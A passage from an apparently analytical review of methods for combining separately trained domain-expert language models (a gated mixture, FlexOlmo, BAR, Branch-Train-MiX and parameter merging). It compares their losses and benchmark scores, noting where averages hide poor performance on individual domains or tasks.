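| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.133 | 4.994 | 0.139 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 5.190 | 5.068 | 0.122 |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 5.226 | 5.099 | 0.127 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 5.042 | 4.890 | 0.152 |
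| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 5.298 | 5.117 | 0.181 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 5.363 | 5.187 | 0.176 |
| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 5.279 | 5.181 | 0.098 |

The gate has a lower loss than the single model in every row. Cortes and colleagues also call it more robust to changes in the mix, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gate's loss varies by 0.30 nats per token between the best and worst rows, almost as much as the single model's 0.32.

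No domain makes up more than half of the test texts in any row of the table. The worst case is always a test set from a single domain, so the table does not include the quantity that the minimax method is meant to minimise. The larger systems have a result for only one test set.

The table allows a rough estimate of the gate's lead over the single model on each domain. A model's raw loss on a mix is the weighted average of its losses on the domains, so the gate's lead on a mix is the weighted average of its leads on the domains. A least-squares fit to the seven leads matches each of them to within 0.01 nats per token. Extended to single domains, it gives a lead of about 0.25 on Wikipedia, 0.17 on web pages and 0.01 on code. The code figure is the least certain and could be off by about 0.05, because the single model's results on one of the code-heavy mixes varied a lot between runs. If the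 estimate is roughly right, the gate would beat the single model on prose but only match it on code. Cortes and colleagues expected code and prose to interfere with each other, but the single model seems to have lost little or nothing on code.

The losses are less reliable than the gate's leads over the single model. Across the six unequal rows, each domain's share averages one third, so the average loss should equal the loss in the first row. Instead, it is 5.090 nats per token rather than 4.994 for the gate, and 5.233 rather than 5.133 for the single model. Both differences are about 0.10, far more than the variation between runs, so the rows probably used different test texts. This makes it unreasonable to compare losses between rows, though the two systems can still be compared within a row if both were tested on the same texts.

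### What the gate adds

In the published training procedure, the gate weights the experts' probabilities for whole texts, so the (log p)/T limit applies. An equal-weight average of the same experts would have a loss within 0.009 nats per token of the gate's. On the equal mix, the average's loss would be at most 5.003, which would keep at least 0.130 of the gate's 0.139 lead over the single model. The average would also beat the single model in all six rows with unequal mixes.

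If the larger test also used 128-token texts, the average would score at most 4.743, still well below the single model's 4.829. In the small test, the most the gate could add is less than the standard deviation between runs, 0.013, so five runs might not have been enough to detect it even if the missing baseline had been included.

Cortes and colleagues also report each expert's loss, which is 5.122 nats per token for the Wikipedia expert, 4.722 for the code expert and 5.623 for the web page expert. They do not say which data they used to measure these losses. If they used the equal mix, the code expert alone would have a lower loss than the gate, which is hard to believe when two-thirds of the texts in that mix are prose.

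The variation between data splits seems to come from each expert's own domain. When the researchers repeated the test with five different splits, the code expert's loss had a standard deviation of 0.788, while the other two experts' losses barely changed. If a system's test data are one-third code, its loss should then have a standard deviation of about a third of that, or 0.263. The standard deviation was 0.257 for the single model and 0.269 for the mixture-of-experts network.

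This reading makes the gate's score hard to explain. The three experts average 5.156 nats per token on their own domains, while the gate scores 4.994, which is 0.162 lower, or about 21 nats per text. A gate over whole texts cannot beat the best expert for each text, so a score this low would require many texts that another domain's expert predicts much better than the domain's own expert. That could happen with code files that are mostly documentation, or with encyclopedia-like web pages, but the gain seems large for such cases.

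The software may instead have averaged next-token probabilities, which can give a lower loss on a text than any single expert. The 0.009 limit would then not apply, though an equal-weight average of next-token probabilities would still be the natural baseline. A table of every expert's loss on every domain would help decide between these explanations.

The experiments also do not control for the benefit of averaging several models, whatever they were trained on. Li and colleagues did so by splitting the training data at random instead of by domain, and those combinations did not perform well. This makes it more likely that specialisation matters in the present test too. But the results do not isolate an effect of minimax training, because Cortes and colleagues did not compare their adversary with equal training weights on real text, and they report its final shares only for the counting task,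 where the shares ended up equal.

### Separately trained models and unseen domains

Earlier work had found that separate training can lower the average loss. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gave a language model a separate set of feed-forward blocks for each domain. An operator can add or remove a domain's blocks, or mix several sets for text from an unfamiliar domain. The design needs domain labels, and the experiments covered only a few large domains.

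Li and colleagues, who trained complete models instead of blocks, also tested domains that no expert had trained on. On these domains too, their combined experts had lower perplexity than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. The gains grew with the number of domains. Cortes and colleagues did not test unseen domains, so Li and colleagues provide better evidence about them, though an average over unseen domains can still hide poor performance on one.

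*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) also reports results for individual domains. It clusters the training data automatically, so it needs no labels, and trains a specialised model for each cluster. In one test, the specialised models were mixture-of-experts networks with 3.8 billion parameters, of which 0.7 billion are active for each token. In every cluster, including the weakest, they had lower perplexity than a single network of the same kind. The average reduction was 2.2%, or about 0.02 nats per token, compared with 13% for the gate's lead of 0.139 nats.

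The smaller figure is probably more typical of models with enough training. The split system stores a model for every cluster, so it has more parameters in total. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, split models of 2.7 billion parameters scored 45.8, compared with 40.7 for a single model of that size and 42.1 for a single model of 7 billion.

Groups of blocks can also specialise within a network that trains on all the data at once. *EMO* (2026) has the router choose a pool of blocks for each document, and every token in the document must use blocks from that pool. Since a document usually belongs to one domain, groups of blocks come to specialise without labels. This approach loses the privacy advantage of separate training, because one developer needs all the data.

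### FlexOlmo

In FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues combine separately trained experts in one network. Each data owner copies the feed-forward blocks of a public model and trains the copy on its own data, while the public blocks run alongside and everything else stays unchanged. The owner also trains one row of the router, which starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents. The developer then joins the blocks and the router rows to build the final system. The full version has a public model and seven experts, with 37 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active.

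The table gives scores on the specialised tests, with up to 1,000 questions per subtask. Higher scores are better. Branch-Train-Merge here means averaging the probabilities from the two best-suited models.

| Test | Domain's own expert | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
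| Scientific papers | 52.0 | 46.3 | 54.3 |

FlexOlmo's largest shortfall is 5.3 points, on poetry. Branch-Train-Merge again falls about 30 points short on maths, although it has the best score on code. It weights each model by how well that model predicts the question, but the model that best predicts the wording of a maths problem may not be the best at solving it. FlexOlmo can use different blocks for every token and layer, which may be why it avoids such a large shortfall.

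The developers can also tune the router on public texts that resemble the private data. This raised the average score over all tests from 51.3 to 52.4, but it lowered the maths score from 52.1 to 48.5 and the code score from 18.6 to 17.2. Poetry, where the combined model did worst relative to the poetry expert, rose from 60.1 to 62.2. An operator who cares most about maths would do better without the tuning.

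Shi and colleagues did not separately test FlexOlmo on unseen domains. The closest evidence comes from six groups of general tasks for which they trained no dedicated expert. FlexOlmo scored higher on all six than the public model and every individual expert. The gain was largest on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where FlexOlmo scored 60.4 and the best individual model scored 56.5. Some of the experts' data, such as the educational texts, are clearly relevant to these tasks, so the tasks are less unfamiliar than an unseen domain would be.

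Whether training on pooled data beats FlexOlmo depends on the computing budget. In their four-model test, Shi and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts network on the pooled data. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so only half the data, this network averaged 46.3 against FlexOlmo's 47.8, but it was better at code, 22.2 against 17.3. With all the data and twice the computation, it beat FlexOlmo in all eight groups of tasks, by nearly 10 points on code. The test was small, but a lead in every group is hard to attribute to chance. Pooled training should not do this well if domains interfere as strongly as Cortes and colleagues suggest.

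A later test favours separate training. Shi and colleagues started from a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and added a maths expert and a code expert. They compared the combined model, FlexOlmo, with OLMo-2 7B, which continued training from the same starting model on pooled data, using the same amount of computation. FlexOlmo matched or beat OLMo-2 7B in every group of tests, scoring 51.0 against 42.6 on maths and 18.9 against 13.3 on code. It also used 2.5 times as much computation to answer each question, so some of the gain may come from its greater size.

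### Training experts to follow instructions

Modern models go through several more stages after learning to predict text, including training on example answers and reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended separate training to these stages with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They began with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. Leaving all the shared layers unchanged, as FlexOlmo does, worked badly, so they gradually allowed these layers to change during training, averaged them across the experts and then trained a small router on 5% of the example answers.

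The last column of the table is a single model that repeated the later stages of training on all the data together.

| Category | Initial model | Expert alone | BAR | Retrained single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Chat | 48.9 | – | 38.7 | 43.2 |
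| Knowledge | 28.5 | – | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | – | 30.8 | 31.8 |

BAR keeps nearly all of each expert's skill. It averages 49.1 across the seven categories, close to the retrained model's 50.5. Its weak points are code, where it scores 9.7 points below the retrained model, and chat, where it scores 10.2 points below the model it started from. An operator could easily overlook chat because it was not one of the four targets and has no new expert.

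Morrison and colleagues state that their method can update experts without degrading existing domains. When they added the experts one at a time, this was broadly true of maths, where the score slipped from 57.9 to 56.2, but not of chat. Adding the maths expert lowered the chat score from 48.9 to 43.4, and adding the code expert lowered it to 38.5. The initial model's feed-forward blocks remain unchanged in the system, so the decline must come from the altered shared layers or from the router using other blocks. The retrained model's chat score also fell, but by about half as much.

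Morrison and colleagues also tested *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), an earlier method that trains complete models separately, puts their feed-forward blocks into one network and averages the remaining layers. The original method then trains the whole network together. Their version with a trained router averaged 46.7, only 2.4 points below BAR, despite a serious weakness in code. It scored 32.1 on code, 17.8 points below BAR, but had the best maths score of any system, 62.1.

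### Merged parameters and the worst task

Averages are equally misleading for systems that merge parameters. *MergeBench* (2025) measures the share of the specialists' performance that a merged model retains, averaged over tasks. With instruction-tuned starting models, the merging methods consistently retained over 90%. But a merged model could average 90% over five tasks if it matched the specialists on four and retained only half their performance on the fifth.

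*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports performance on the worst task in each of 25 groups drawn from Lots-of-LoRAs, a collection of small task-specific adaptations. In about two-thirds of the groups, merging reduced performance on the worst task by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models on every task. The two studies use different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, an operator who needs a minimum level of performance on every task should not rely on high average retention.

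The amount of separate training seems to matter a great deal. In Morrison and colleagues' tests, the initial model scored 31.3 overall. Averaging the parameters of complete models gave a score of 36.9 when the specialists had separate training only in the later, instruction-following stages. When the maths and code specialists had first trained on large collections of domain text, the averaged model scored 6.5, with 0.3 on maths and 0.4 on code. The extra training helps a specialist in its own domain but moves the specialists' parameters so far apart that their average no longer works as a language model.
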